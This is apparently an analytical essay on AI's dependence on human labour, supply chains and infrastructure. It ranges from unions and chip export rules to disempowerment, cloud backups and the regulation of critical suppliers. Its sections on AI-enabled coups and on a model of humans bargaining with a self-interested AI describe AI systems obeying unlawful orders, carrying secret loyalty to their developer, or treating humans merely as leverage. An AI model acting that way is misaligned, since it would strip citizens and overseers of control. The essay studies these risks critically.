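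Data centre developers depend on skilled workers, but building unions also depend on data centres for work. Data centres provide at least 40 percent of the hours that building union members work in the Columbus area of Ohio, and at least half for one electricians' branch around Washington. A boycott would cost these members much of their income, while developers could still hire non-union workers.

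Cooperation has given the unions record membership, labour agreements on several large sites and money for apprenticeships, and it has given the companies trained workers and political allies. Wright argued that strong unions can benefit employers, for example by helping to organise training. Because the unions have sided with the companies, neighbours who object to data centres have lost a possible ally.

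Construction unions may have more room to bargain as opposition to data centres grows. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) cites polls in which 61 percent of Americans opposed local data centres in July and 75 percent in August. It argues that the unions could ask for safety measures, job protection and a share of profits in return for their support. That support may matter more than the threat of a strike to a developer that needs a council's approval.

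### The concrete drivers

Workers without rare skills can delay the construction of a fab. In June 2026, a strike by South Korean concrete drivers disrupted large semiconductor sites and reportedly stalled construction of Samsung and SK Hynix fabs (Chen, 2026, *South Korea concrete strike clouds chip supply*).

Concrete mixer drivers in Korea had workplace bargaining power partly because ready-mixed concrete starts to set within hours, so builders can't stockpile it or bring it from far away. For many years the government also restricted new registrations of mixer trucks, which kept trucks scarce and made the existing drivers harder to replace.

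The drivers' strike did not stop fabs already making chips. Delaying a new fab by a few weeks does not affect chip supply until the fab was due to open, perhaps years later. The drivers could therefore put immediate pressure on builders and concrete companies, but they had much less power over AI companies. The disruption also does little to show whether the drivers gained anything from it.

### Data workers are easier to replace

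AI developers also rely on people who label images, rate answers and remove harmful material. Many work for subcontractors in countries such as Kenya and India. *Labor Power and the Role of Subcontracting in the AI Economy* (Ahmad, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 Kenyan data workers lost their jobs after Meta ended its contract with the labelling company Sama.

Meta needed the kind of work these people did, but it could buy it elsewhere. Ahmad describes an earlier example from 2020, when the subcontractor Cognizant gave up its moderation work for Meta. Similar companies took over, and much of Cognizant's staff in Hyderabad moved to another large contractor. Surveillance remained heavy and pay low. A strike at one contractor would therefore have little effect unless workers at the others joined it.

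Organising across contractors is hard because confidentiality agreements keep workers from sharing information, and many don't know which technology company they ultimately work for. Ahmad contrasts these workers with garment workers, some of whom have won agreements through unions that negotiated with suppliers. In the Sama case, Meta had all the power. Doctors and programmers who check specialised AI answers are harder to replace and can probably ask for more, but only as individuals with scarce skills.

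### AI engineers and their employers

Leading AI researchers have exceptional marketplace bargaining power. In 2025, Meta reportedly offered some of them pay packages worth more than $100 million. They can negotiate raises without a union, but they have found it harder to control what their companies do.

Skilled workers had their clearest success at OpenAI. On 17 November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within three days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Microsoft had offered jobs to all of them. Altman returned within five days of his dismissal, and most of the board left.

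OpenAI could not have replaced nearly all its researchers, and Microsoft's offer to hire them made their threat to leave believable. The board's decision to fire Altman also put at risk a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about 86 billion dollars. Altman and the employees who held shares gained the most. But the staff had the support of both Altman and Microsoft, the company's largest investor, so the episode is weak evidence that staff could force a change that both opposed.

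Protests over military work have had mixed results. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract.

The protests of 2026 achieved less. After Anthropic refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter urging their own companies to keep the same limits. OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon anyway. It soon added clearer language against domestic surveillance, though public criticism may have mattered as much as staff criticism. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over the agreement. In April, hundreds of Google employees asked the company to refuse classified military work, but Google reportedly went ahead with a Pentagon agreement.

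The employers and the Pentagon got most of what they wanted in 2026. A letter puts little pressure on a company unless the signatories are ready to leave, and only a few people resigned. Those who objected to military work also had fewer places to go, because several of the leading developers had accepted it. The government was also hard to oppose, because it had just shown with Anthropic that it would punish a developer for refusing its terms.

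### How states withhold skilled workers

In October 2022, along with its controls on chips and chipmaking tools, the United States began requiring American citizens, permanent residents and companies to get a licence before helping to make advanced chips in China. The rule applies to Americans wherever they live, even if their work uses no American technology. American toolmakers withdrew staff from the Chinese memory maker YMTC within days, and ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China.

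The rule worked quickly because a state can give orders to its own citizens and a fab can't stockpile experienced engineers. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens in senior positions at listed Chinese chip companies. They had to leave their jobs or risk breaking American law. Some left, and Gerald Yin, founder of the toolmaker AMEC, later gave up his American citizenship.

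Washington somewhat delayed China's chip industry, but YMTC kept producing. Chinese companies could train their own people or hire from countries with looser rules, and former ASML engineers later worked on China's prototype EUV machine. As with the chip controls, Washington denied China something it needed but did not win a concession.

Control over maintenance could provide longer-lasting leverage. Unlike an accelerator, a lithography machine depends on its maker for spare parts, software updates and skilled engineers. Dutch controls require ASML to get licences for some of the equipment, software and technical help it provides to Chinese customers. If ASML stopped servicing its machines in China, Chinese fabs would probably produce more faulty chips and gradually lose machines to breakdowns, though they could delay this by stocking parts and training their own technicians.

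In 2024, the United States pressed the Dutch government to further restrict ASML's servicing of machines in China. The Dutch prime minister, Dick Schoof, replied that his government would take ASML's economic interests into account. China was one of ASML's largest markets, so a complete halt would have hurt the Netherlands by reducing ASML's revenue, while the United States would have gained most of the strategic benefit.

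Taiwan and South Korea control skilled workers mainly to keep their lead in chipmaking. In 2021 Taiwan told recruitment companies to remove advertisements for jobs in China. A 2022 Taiwanese law set prison terms of up to 12 years for passing key technologies to foreign powers, and people who do certain state-funded research now need permission to travel to China. In March 2025 Taiwanese investigators said they were looking into whether 11 Chinese companies, including the foundry SMIC, had recruited engineers illegally.

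A 2022 South Korean law lets the government designate specialists in strategic industries. Companies can then make agreements with them that restrict moves to foreign competitors. Courts also enforce ordinary non-compete agreements. In 2024 a court barred a former SK Hynix researcher from working for the American company Micron for several months. In February 2025 another court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for passing memory technology to the Chinese company CXMT.

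These measures protect trade secrets, but they also weaken engineers' bargaining power at home. Suppose an engineer earns 100,000 dollars and a Chinese company offers her 300,000. Her employer might have to pay her far more to keep her. If the law forbids the move and a local rival offers only 120,000, her employer only has to match that. The state and the employer both gain, and the engineer bears most of the cost.

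When a government closes off jobs abroad, how much leverage engineers lose depends on how many employers remain at home. A Korean memory engineer can still move between Samsung and SK Hynix, and that competition helped Samsung's workers in 2026. Taiwan has other chip companies, but none can offer the same leading-edge work as TSMC, so its engineers probably lose more.

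## Would automation end the leverage that comes from being needed?

Workers and citizens gain leverage by striking or refusing to serve only while somebody needs them. If AI and robots could do nearly all the work of running companies and governments, employers and rulers would lose much less when people refused. Whether most people would then be powerless depends on which tasks still require humans and on what other protection people have.

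### Why states and companies serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing power. People influence governments and companies by voting, striking or boycotting, but the paper suggests that being needed may matter even more. States need people to work, pay taxes and serve in armies, which has given rulers practical reasons to educate them and extend their rights. If AI did the work instead, those reasons would weaken even if every law stayed the same.

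Each step towards this outcome could look sensible. A company that replaces staff with AI can undercut one that does not, and a government may adopt AI weapons because its rivals have them. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that fixing one problem can worsen another. Taxing AI profits to support people without work, for example, would give them an income but leave them dependent on a government that no longer needed them.

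The tax argument can be put in numbers. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, cite a formula by the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that taxes on labour can raise, as a share of GDP:

L ÷ (1 + εL)

Here L is labour's share of income, and ε measures how much people reduce their taxable work when taxes rise. If ε is 1, the maximum falls from 37.5 percent of GDP when labour receives 60 percent of income to 9 percent when labour receives 10 percent. A government could replace the lost money by taxing AI companies, but it would then have more reason to please those companies and less reason to help its citizens become productive.

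The political scientist Agustina Paglayan found that states often expanded primary schooling after internal conflicts, in order to teach obedience. Kulveit and colleagues cite Paglayan but present public schooling partly as a response to the state's need for educated workers. Rulers who fear a rebellion have a reason to attend to people whose labour they don't need. Automating work would not remove that reason unless AI also made rebellion hopeless, which Kulveit and colleagues think surveillance and autonomous weapons might do.

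Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse. People who saw their position weakening would organise, and the resulting conflict could slow or redirect the use of AI. This is a good objection to the idea of a smooth, unresisted decline, but it does not show that resistance would succeed. People would have a better chance if they resisted while they could still strike.

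### The comparison with oil states

A *rentier state* relies largely on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on its citizens. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) summarises the resource-curse hypothesis as the idea that rulers who can extract wealth from the ground have less reason to provide education, infrastructure or freedom. Kulveit and colleagues use rentier states as an existing example of what happens when a government needs its people less.

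The evidence for a resource curse is mixed. Using data on 113 countries, Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed individual countries over long periods and found that they did not generally become less democratic as they relied more on oil. Jørgen Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and found a harmful effect after about 1980. They attribute the change to the nationalisations of the 1970s, which gave governments much of the oil income that foreign companies had previously kept.

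If that explanation is right, the effect depends on who receives the profits from AI. Those profits go first to private companies, most of them American, so a government would resemble an oil state only if it taxed those companies heavily or owned large stakes in them. A country that rented AI from abroad could lose tax revenue from workers without gaining a new source of revenue.

Institutions matter too. Norway was an established democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But Norway still needs nurses, soldiers and taxpayers, so its experience can't show whether a democracy would survive if it needed hardly anyone.

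People in a rentier state may also live well. Saudi Arabia and Oman are high-income countries, so Irwin and colleagues are wrong to group them with Venezuela as places where most citizens live in abject poverty. Gulf monarchies give their citizens public jobs and subsidised services but little political power. Kulveit and colleagues call a similar outcome *relative disempowerment*, in which people remain comfortable but lose influence. In *absolute disempowerment*, they can no longer secure even basic necessities. The Gulf is better evidence for the danger of relative disempowerment than of absolute disempowerment, because its rulers still need loyal citizens.

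### Why power grabs have needed many helpers

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) applies a similar argument to the seizure of power. Anyone taking over a country needs soldiers to occupy buildings, officials to carry out orders, and enough of the public to go along. AI could remove this check by doing the work of the people who might refuse.

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers moved slowly, and some commanders did not carry out orders to drag lawmakers out. The assembly voted to end martial law less than three hours after Yoon's announcement. Robots that followed every order might have cleared the building before the vote.

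A simple calculation shows why numbers matter. If a plot needs n people and each refuses with probability r, independently of the others, the chance that nobody refuses is

(1 − r)ⁿ

If each person has a 2 percent chance of refusing, a plot that needs 100 people has a 13 percent chance of facing no refusals, while one that needs ten has an 82 percent chance. This calculation is simplified, because real soldiers watch one another and don't decide independently, and a plot can survive a few refusals. But copies of one AI model would be far more alike than soldiers are, so if one copy obeyed an unlawful order, the others probably would too.

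Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could openly order AI systems loyal to him, a developer could secretly build loyalty to itself into systems it sells to the army, or a small group could have sole access to AI that is exceptionally good at planning or hacking. The second and third dangers grow when only a few companies build the best models, because a plotter would need to control fewer companies.

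No government has yet fallen this way, and armies still rely on people to supply and repair their machines. Training the AI to refuse unlawful orders would restore part of the check, as long as the plotters did not control the training.

### A model of bargaining with AI

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) examines the common hope that people and AI will stay on good terms because they need each other. In biology, *mutualism* is a relationship that leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other. The paper models AI as a party with its own goals that divides a fixed stock of resources with humanity.

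Two quantities describe human leverage. The first, θ (theta), is the fraction of its full productivity that AI would keep without human help, from 0 (complete dependence) to 1 (complete independence). The second, γ (gamma), is the damage people could do to AI if bargaining failed, as a fraction of the most AI could produce.

If AI does not care about people, it gives them resources only in return for their help. That help is worth 1 − θ of its output, so it will give up at most that fraction of the resources. Let h be the share people need to be as well off as they were before AI, and m the share they need to keep working at all. A bargain can benefit both sides only if

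θ < 1 − max(h, m)

If people can also threaten damage, the most AI would concede rises to 1 − θ + γ. But a settlement based only on threats is not mutualism, because AI would be better off without people.

Even when a bargain could benefit both sides, people may end up worse off than before AI. Each side will accept any offer that beats its *fallback payoff*, which is what it would get if the talks failed. A farmer who expects to lose half the farm in a fight with a neighbour may agree to hand over a third of it. The farmer keeps more land than by fighting, but still has less than before the neighbour came.

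Mohseni's formula for people's payoff from a share x of the resources is 1 − e^(−sx), where s is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, people have all the resources and s is 1, so their payoff is 0.63. Suppose AI raises s to 3. People then need only a third of the resources to be as well off as before, and both sides can gain as long as θ is below two-thirds. Suppose also, as in one of Mohseni's examples, that a failed bargain would cost people half of their old payoff and that they need 5 percent of the resources to keep working.

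The agreement is the division that maximises

(people's gain over their fallback)^(1 − p) × (AI's gain over its fallback)^p

where p is AI's bargaining power, from 0 to 1. With γ at zero, this gives:

| AI's independence (θ) | Most that AI would give up | People's payoff compared with before AI, equal power (p = 0.5) | The same, strong AI (p = 0.85) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 109% | 76% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 84% | 62% |
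| 0.8 | 20% | 61% | 53% |
| 1 | nothing | 50% | 50% |

When θ is 0.6, AI would give up as much as 40 percent of the resources to keep people's help. People need only 33 percent to match their old payoff, but with equal bargaining power they get 25 percent because their fallback is poor. When AI is fully independent, there is nothing to trade and people get only their fallback.

The threat of damage can help people bargain with AI. The parameter γ is the damage people could do relative to AI's output. With θ at 0.8, AI would accept a bargain that restored people's old payoff if γ were above 0.13. With full independence, γ would have to exceed one-third. If AI's output grew tenfold while the damage people could do stayed the same, γ would fall to a tenth of its old value.

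These results depend on assumptions that Mohseni states but does not prove. The model does not show that θ will rise as AI improves, and θ could stay low if new tasks for people kept appearing. The results also depend on how productive AI makes people. If s were 10 instead of 3, people would need only a tenth of the resources, and both sides could gain until θ reached 0.9. If AI could get what it wanted without taking anything from people, they would keep their old payoff even if bargaining failed.

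The least realistic assumption for today's AI is that it bargains as a single party with its own goals, because companies and governments own and direct AI systems. Mohseni answers that if AI remains a tool, the second party is whoever controls it. θ then measures how well the owners of chips and data centres could manage without everybody else, and the outcome depends on how much those owners care about other people.

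Mohseni also asks which people would keep their leverage. If several identical groups can supply what AI needs, they undercut each other until each receives only its fallback payoff, however badly AI needs the input. A group that controls a chokepoint can demand more. In one computed example, an elite of 5 percent that controls the computing supply chain stays better off than before AI until θ reaches about 0.92, even if AI cares nothing for people. The rest of the population already needs AI to care about it a great deal at a θ of 0.5. But Mohseni assumed that the rest has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. If both are set to the elite's levels, the rest is also safe at 0.5, so the example illustrates unequal bargaining positions but does not explain how they arise.

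### How the last human tasks can become more valuable

Partial automation can strengthen the workers who remain. Suppose a data hall takes nine months of one designer's time and one month of one electrician's, so that 90 designers and 10 electricians complete ten halls a month. AI then takes over the design at almost no cost. If nobody else can learn the wiring, output stays at ten halls a month, but the money that used to pay for ten months of work on each hall is now available for the electrician's one month. Competing builders could bid electricians' pay up to ten times its old level. If the 90 designers can retrain, they could all become electricians and raise output, and no small group would have leverage over the builders.

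Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls the tasks that still need people weak links. A computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones concludes that economic growth will speed up only after machines take over the vast majority of the weak links, which could take a long time. People who do the remaining tasks might be well paid throughout.

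High pay also gives employers a reason to automate those tasks next. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that the productivity of capital at a given task has historically grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labour. Machines may therefore be the cheaper option in ten years for a task that people do more cheaply today.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models where this process would end if AI could eventually do every kind of work and computing power kept growing. It calls work such as producing energy or maintaining infrastructure a *bottleneck*, because the economy cannot keep growing without more of it. Work that the economy can grow without expanding, perhaps including hospitality and crafts, is *supplementary*. In the model, AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work, because people could not expand their share of it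 fast enough. People can still earn wages, and on average these are higher than before such AI, but nobody will pay a worker more than the cost of the computing needed to do the same job.

Labour's share of income then cannot exceed

H ÷ (Q + H)

where Q is the world's computing power and H is the computing power needed to replace all human work. Restrepo uses estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second for a human brain. Taking the middle of that range, eight billion people amount to 8 × 10²⁶. His figure for the world's computers, 10²¹, is out of date, since the roughly 44 million H100 equivalents of mid-2026 alone amount to about 9 × 10²² at 8-bit precision. That total would have to grow about 9,000 times before the limit on labour's share fell to one-half, which would take nine or ten years at the recent rate of 2.6 times a year. The true date could be far from this, because AI may need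 much more or much less computing than a brain to do the same job.

Restrepo assumes that computers will also be able to do physical work by controlling machines. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes that assumption. If machines could never do one essential physical task, the economy would still need human labour however much computing power it had. People would keep a task that machines could do only with a great deal of computing power, but only while computing power was limited. The paper assumes that such physical bottlenecks exist and does not show that any will last.

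### How much of AI's supply chain still needs people

Chip fabs already do much of their routine work without people. In a modern fab, vehicles on overhead tracks carry sealed boxes of wafers between machines, and software routes each box. This helps explain why Samsung kept making most of its memory chips during the stoppage of April 2026. People still install and repair the machines, trace defects and adjust the process, and TSMC employs more than 80,000 of them. TSMC postponed production at its first Arizona fab from 2024 to 2025 because it could not find enough workers skilled enough to install the equipment, and it brought in technicians from Taiwan.

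Data centres take many people to build but few to run. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that a large site in Abilene, Texas, would need about 1,500 construction workers but only about 100 permanent staff. Contractors use robots for narrow jobs such as marking floor plans and drilling ceilings, while people do most of the wiring, pipework and repairs. Running a site remotely saves little labour if somebody still has to drive there to replace a failed cooling pump.

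Staff numbers are an imperfect guide to dependence, because 100 people who can keep a site running may matter more than 1,500 who could be replaced within a week. Judging by them, though, θ still seems close to zero for the supply chain as a whole. Without people, chip plants would stop, and power stations and data centres would break down one after another. Even if AI can write most of a company's software, this won't change until machines can also do the physical work.

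### A few specialists and everybody else

A society can depend on human work without depending on most humans. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) shows this with a simple model of jobs. Let β be the share of tasks that machines can do, and suppose that a person keeps a job unless machines can do all of its n core tasks. If tasks fall to machines independently of one another, the share of jobs that people keep is

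1 − βⁿ

If each job has ten core tasks, people keep 65 percent of jobs when machines can do 90 percent of tasks, 10 percent when machines can do 99 percent, and 1 percent when machines can do 99.9 percent. Near full automation, total labour income and the number of jobs shrink at the same rate, so average pay in the remaining jobs need not collapse, and a technician could still earn a good salary after nearly everyone else had lost theirs.

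Similar tasks would tend to be automated together rather than at random. An AI system that can do one kind of office work can usually do others, while many kinds of physical repair may all remain hard to automate. Whole occupations could therefore disappear while others barely changed, and the workers with leverage might be electricians and machine technicians rather than the best educated.

Those specialists could use their position to defend everybody's interests, but only if they chose to. Samsung's memory workers won bonuses that most of their colleagues did not get. A government can also buy off a small group, or order it back to work, more easily than a whole population. A general strike by people whose work nobody needs would be ineffective unless the few essential workers joined it.

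### Votes and law after economic leverage

The right to vote does not depend directly on economic usefulness. Pensioners in rich countries do little paid work, yet governments are reluctant to cut their pensions because so many of them vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026) responds to fears of disempowerment by arguing that people would keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. The example of pensioners is encouraging but not a complete test, because their societies still need their children and grandchildren to work.

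*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) is more sceptical, arguing that the right to vote does not guarantee control over those who own AI, because free elections have long coexisted with great inequalities of wealth and influence. This weakens the case for relying on votes alone, but elections have also produced taxes, labour laws and public pensions that owners opposed.

Kulveit and colleagues foresee a subtler problem, in which voters could still remove a government but might find it hard to change what the state does. Politicians might rely on AI to draft laws that few people understand, and companies made rich by AI could spend more on influencing politicians and voters.

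Laws and votes also depend on somebody to enforce them. A court can order a government to hold an election or return a citizen's property, but officials and police have to carry out the order. If AI systems replaced them, citizens' rights would depend on whom those systems obeyed. Even a population with no economic leverage could keep its rights if the systems obeyed courts and elected bodies. If they obeyed only a president or a company, the same laws might offer little protection, and there would be no officials or police left to refuse orders.

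## What reduces the vulnerability, and at what cost?

Backups, stockpiles and second suppliers cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong, and each protects against only some failures. For example, a second cloud region doesn't help in a chip shortage, and a new fab in Arizona doesn't prevent a software fault at Amazon.

### Backups for cloud users

Keeping a standby copy of its service in another region of the same cloud protects a company from a fire, a power cut or a control-plane failure in one region. The company is still exposed to faults in software that the provider runs everywhere, as Microsoft's customers were in November 2026, and to the provider closing its account. A copy at a second provider protects against those dangers too, but the company has to build its service twice or use only features that both clouds offer. Containers and open-source databases make software easier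 to move, but using them means giving up convenient proprietary services such as Amazon's DynamoDB.

A standby is worthwhile if

H × L × a > C

where H is the expected hours of outage a year, L is the loss per hour, a is the share of the loss that the standby would avert, and C is its yearly cost. Suppose a company pays 2 million dollars a year for its cloud and expects 10.5 hours of outage a year, the average for an AWS customer that the 2024 and 2025 failures in Northern Virginia hit in full. The costs and averted shares in the table are assumptions.

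| Backup | Yearly cost | Share of loss averted | Hourly loss at which it pays for itself | Hourly loss at which it beats the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential functions only, on a second cloud | $0.1 million | 40% | $24,000 | – |
| Full copy in a second region | $0.6 million | 60% | $95,000 | $238,000 |
| Full copy on a second cloud | $1.6 million | 85% | $179,000 | $381,000 |

A company that loses 200,000 dollars an hour could justify any of the three, but it would gain most from the cheapest. The full copy on a second cloud would save it about 185,000 dollars a year after costs, while copying only the essential functions would save 740,000. With half as many hours of outage, all the thresholds would double. The formula also treats one ten-hour outage like ten one-hour outages, so it undervalues backups for companies that could survive the short outages but not the long one.

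The British online bank Monzo has the cheapest kind of backup. Its main systems run on AWS, and a much smaller set of programs on Google Cloud can take over card payments, transfers and a few other essentials. Monzo's engineers have put the cost of running the backup at about 1 percent of the cost of running the main system, though writing and maintaining a second set of software must add to that. Neely (2026), in *Revolut and the Google Cloud outage*, contrasts Monzo's design with that of Revolut, whose app and cards failed when one Google zone in London lost power, and blames the failure on design as much as bad luck. The comparison is a little unfair, because a Google failure threatens only Monzo's backup.

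The payments company Form3 runs its service on several clouds at once, according to Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*. If one cloud fails, nobody has to start a standby, but the remaining clouds need enough spare capacity to carry all the traffic. Banks that use Form3 also all depend on its software, which is presumably one reason the British government now treats Form3 itself as a critical supplier.

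Spare capacity is especially expensive for companies that run their own AI models. At an assumed rent of $2.50 an hour each, 1,000 idle accelerators cost almost $22 million a year. A company that uses a model through an API pays per request, so a backup model costs little beyond testing until the first one fails.

*The AI Resilience Gap* proposes sorting AI systems by what a firm could do without them. A *substitutable* system has a replacement that the firm could adopt in time. A *degradable* one has a worse alternative, such as a call centre that can take over from a chatbot. An *irreducible* one has neither. A bank that replaces its rules for spotting suspicious payments with a model and then deletes the rules has made the model irreducible. It could have avoided this by keeping the rules up to date.

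The paper's best point is that a fallback with no staff or practice behind it gives no protection. Suppose a standby would prevent 80 percent of a company's outage losses, but it works only half the time because nobody has rehearsed the switch. It then prevents only 40 percent on average, and an outage must cost the company twice as much per hour to justify the standby. Manual fallbacks have limits even when staff use them. *Microsoft Outage Raises Questions Over UK Control of Critical Digital Infrastructure* (Breese, 2026) reports that some British medical staff turned to paper records during the Microsoft outage, but hospitals still had to cancel some appointments and operations.

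### Fabs and packaging outside Taiwan

TSMC's first fab in Arizona has made 4-nanometre chips since late 2024, for customers including Apple, AMD and Nvidia. In October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC presented the fab's first wafer of Blackwell processors, Nvidia's main AI product at the time. These processors generally go to Taiwan for packaging until TSMC opens its planned packaging plants in Arizona, and most of the memory stacks come from South Korea. The packaging company Amkor is also building a plant near Phoenix, where it planned to start production in 2028.

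AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in 2025 that chips from Arizona cost her company between 5 and 20 percent more than the same chips from Taiwan. The research firm TechInsights estimated that processing a wafer in Arizona costs TSMC less than 10 percent more. The difference hardly matters for an accelerator. If the processor accounts for 1,000 dollars of a product that sells for 30,000, a 20 percent premium adds 200 dollars, or less than 1 percent of the price. It matters more for cheap chips with thin profits.

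Taxpayers and shareholders bear other costs. The US government awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion in grants, and TSMC has told investors to expect its foreign fabs to lower its gross margin by two to four percentage points.

C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said in 2025 that Arizona would eventually have about 30 percent of the company's capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips. That could protect more than 30 percent of AI companies' supply, because they could outbid phone makers for the wafers. But this advantage shrinks as AI's share of production grows, and the plan depends on packaging and memory capacity expanding at the same pace.

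TSMC owns the fabs in Arizona as well as those in Taiwan, so the Arizona fabs offer less protection from a fault within the company. In August 2018 a computer virus spread from a newly installed tool to TSMC fabs in several Taiwanese cities and disrupted production for about three days.

A second foundry would protect customers from trouble at TSMC, but they would have to adapt their designs to its process. Elon Musk said in 2025 that both TSMC and Samsung would make Tesla's AI5 chip, in slightly different versions. If adapting a design costs 200 million dollars, a company that sells a million chips pays an extra 200 dollars per chip, while one that sells 10,000 pays an extra 20,000 dollars per chip. Only the largest buyers can afford to do this, but smaller ones would benefit if those orders kept a second foundry in business.

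### What is worth stockpiling

Stockpiling chips is expensive because they go out of date. If accelerators lose 30 percent of their value each year and borrowing costs 8 percent, holding a billion dollars' worth costs 380 million dollars a year. Holding the same value of gallium costs about 80 million dollars a year plus storage, and the metal stays useful. At an assumed 1,000 dollars a kilogram, the world's entire gallium output for 2025 would have cost about 900 million dollars.

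AI developers can hold computing power in reserve by using some of their accelerators for work that can wait, such as experiments, and interrupting that work when a supplier fails. This costs less than leaving accelerators idle because they do useful work in normal times, but it helps only if the accelerators are not in the data centre that failed.

A stockpile helps most when the interruption ends by itself or somebody can build another source before the stockpile runs out. A government that imposes an embargo can wait until the stockpile is gone. Akimitsu recommends stockpiling chiefly tungsten, processed rare earths and Congolese cobalt ore, because new supplies of these would take longest to develop.

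### Why refining can move

Mineral refining is more concentrated than mineral deposits. China, for example, refines most of the world's cobalt but has only 1.3 percent of the reserves. Brazil has about a quarter of the world's reserves of both graphite and rare earths, yet it produces little graphite and almost no rare earths. Akimitsu concludes that investment created most of this concentration, so investment elsewhere can reduce it.

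Gallium supply is the easiest to expand, because a refinery that already processes aluminium ore can add equipment to extract it. Akimitsu cites a study estimating that existing aluminium and zinc processing could yield five times current gallium output. A new mine, by contrast, typically takes a decade or more from discovery to first production, including four or five years of construction.

Geology still matters for some minerals. Reserves of cobalt, tungsten and rare earths have concentration scores between about 2,800 and 3,400, well above the American threshold of 1,800. Making a material synthetically doesn't necessarily reduce concentration. Manufacturers can make graphite from petroleum coke, but the process needs cheap electricity, and China makes 91 to 94 percent of the synthetic graphite pure enough for batteries.

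A *price floor* can protect a new refinery from being undercut by an established one. Suppose a government guarantees 500 dollars a kilogram to a gallium plant that makes 100 tonnes a year. If the market price falls to 250, the government pays the plant 25 million dollars a year. It pays nothing while the price stays above 500, and the guarantee may discourage a price war. But if the price stays low for decades, the government has to keep paying for decades.

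Chip makers could afford to pay the new refineries more, since gallium is a tiny part of their costs. But each has a reason to buy the cheapest gallium and hope its competitors support the new refineries, which is an argument for public money or a shared levy.

Akimitsu cites South Korea's drive to build heavy industry in the 1970s, where the gains outlasted the subsidies, as evidence that such support can work. The evidence is encouraging but indirect, because the Korean government was trying to build industries that would eventually compete on cost, whereas a gallium plant might need help for as long as China could undercut it.

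### What financial regulators can demand

When a bank decides how much to spend on backups, it counts its own losses but not those of a shop whose customers cannot pay during an outage. It will therefore tend to buy less protection than society needs. It also cannot see how many other banks depend on the same supplier. Regulators can address both problems.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial firms since January 2025. Firms must record their technology suppliers, test their own systems and report serious incidents. European supervisors use the supplier records to decide which suppliers are critical. They have named 19, according to Katten's *HM Treasury designates four critical third parties to the UK financial system*. The list includes AWS, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Bloomberg, Orange and Tata Consultancy Services, according to National Technology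 News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered 'critical' tech providers to financial sector*.

European supervisors can inspect these companies and recommend changes. If a company withholds information, the supervisors can fine it up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day, for up to six months. For a company with annual turnover of 365 billion dollars, the maximum is 10 million dollars a day, or about 1.8 billion in total. The supervisors cannot fine a company for rejecting a recommendation, but national authorities can ultimately order banks to stop using the company's services. That threat is hard to believe when the banks could not quickly switch providers.

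Britain has a similar regime for what it calls *critical third parties*. The Treasury decides which suppliers to include, generally on the advice of the Bank of England and two financial regulators, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Critical third parties*. The Treasury named Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in July 2026, and added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 in November.

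Companies designated under the UK's critical third parties regime must follow six basic rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations 'bring UK critical third parties regime to life'*. Cloud providers must also test their resilience and assess themselves regularly, according to Tech Monitor. Regulators can demand information from these suppliers and enforce rules written for them. The 2023 law behind the regime lets regulators criticise a supplier publicly or bar it from serving financial firms, but not fine it.

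Google's London failure came three months after the regime began. It also hit customers of Barclays and Bank of Scotland, according to King (2026) in *Google Cloud outage causes disruption across UK banks*. Neely calls the outage a real-world test of the regime and says the regulators' response will show what their new powers are for. Three months is little time to change a data centre's backup power, so the failure does not show that the regime is useless. In late November the Bank of England said that the Google and Microsoft outages showed why financial firms should not rely too heavily on one supplier, according to the Chinese financial website East Money. This was advice to the cloud companies' customers. There is still no clear case of either the British or the European powers making a cloud more reliable.

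The British rules cover only services that are systemically important to finance (UK government, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*). The Microsoft outage also disrupted hospitals, police forces and courts, but the regulators have no such powers over the services Microsoft provides to them.

### Should the rules cover AI models?

Neither the European nor the British list includes a company that mainly develops AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to models through their clouds, but British supervision does not cover every service a listed company sells. In January 2026 the British parliament's Treasury Committee urged the government to designate the main AI and cloud providers.

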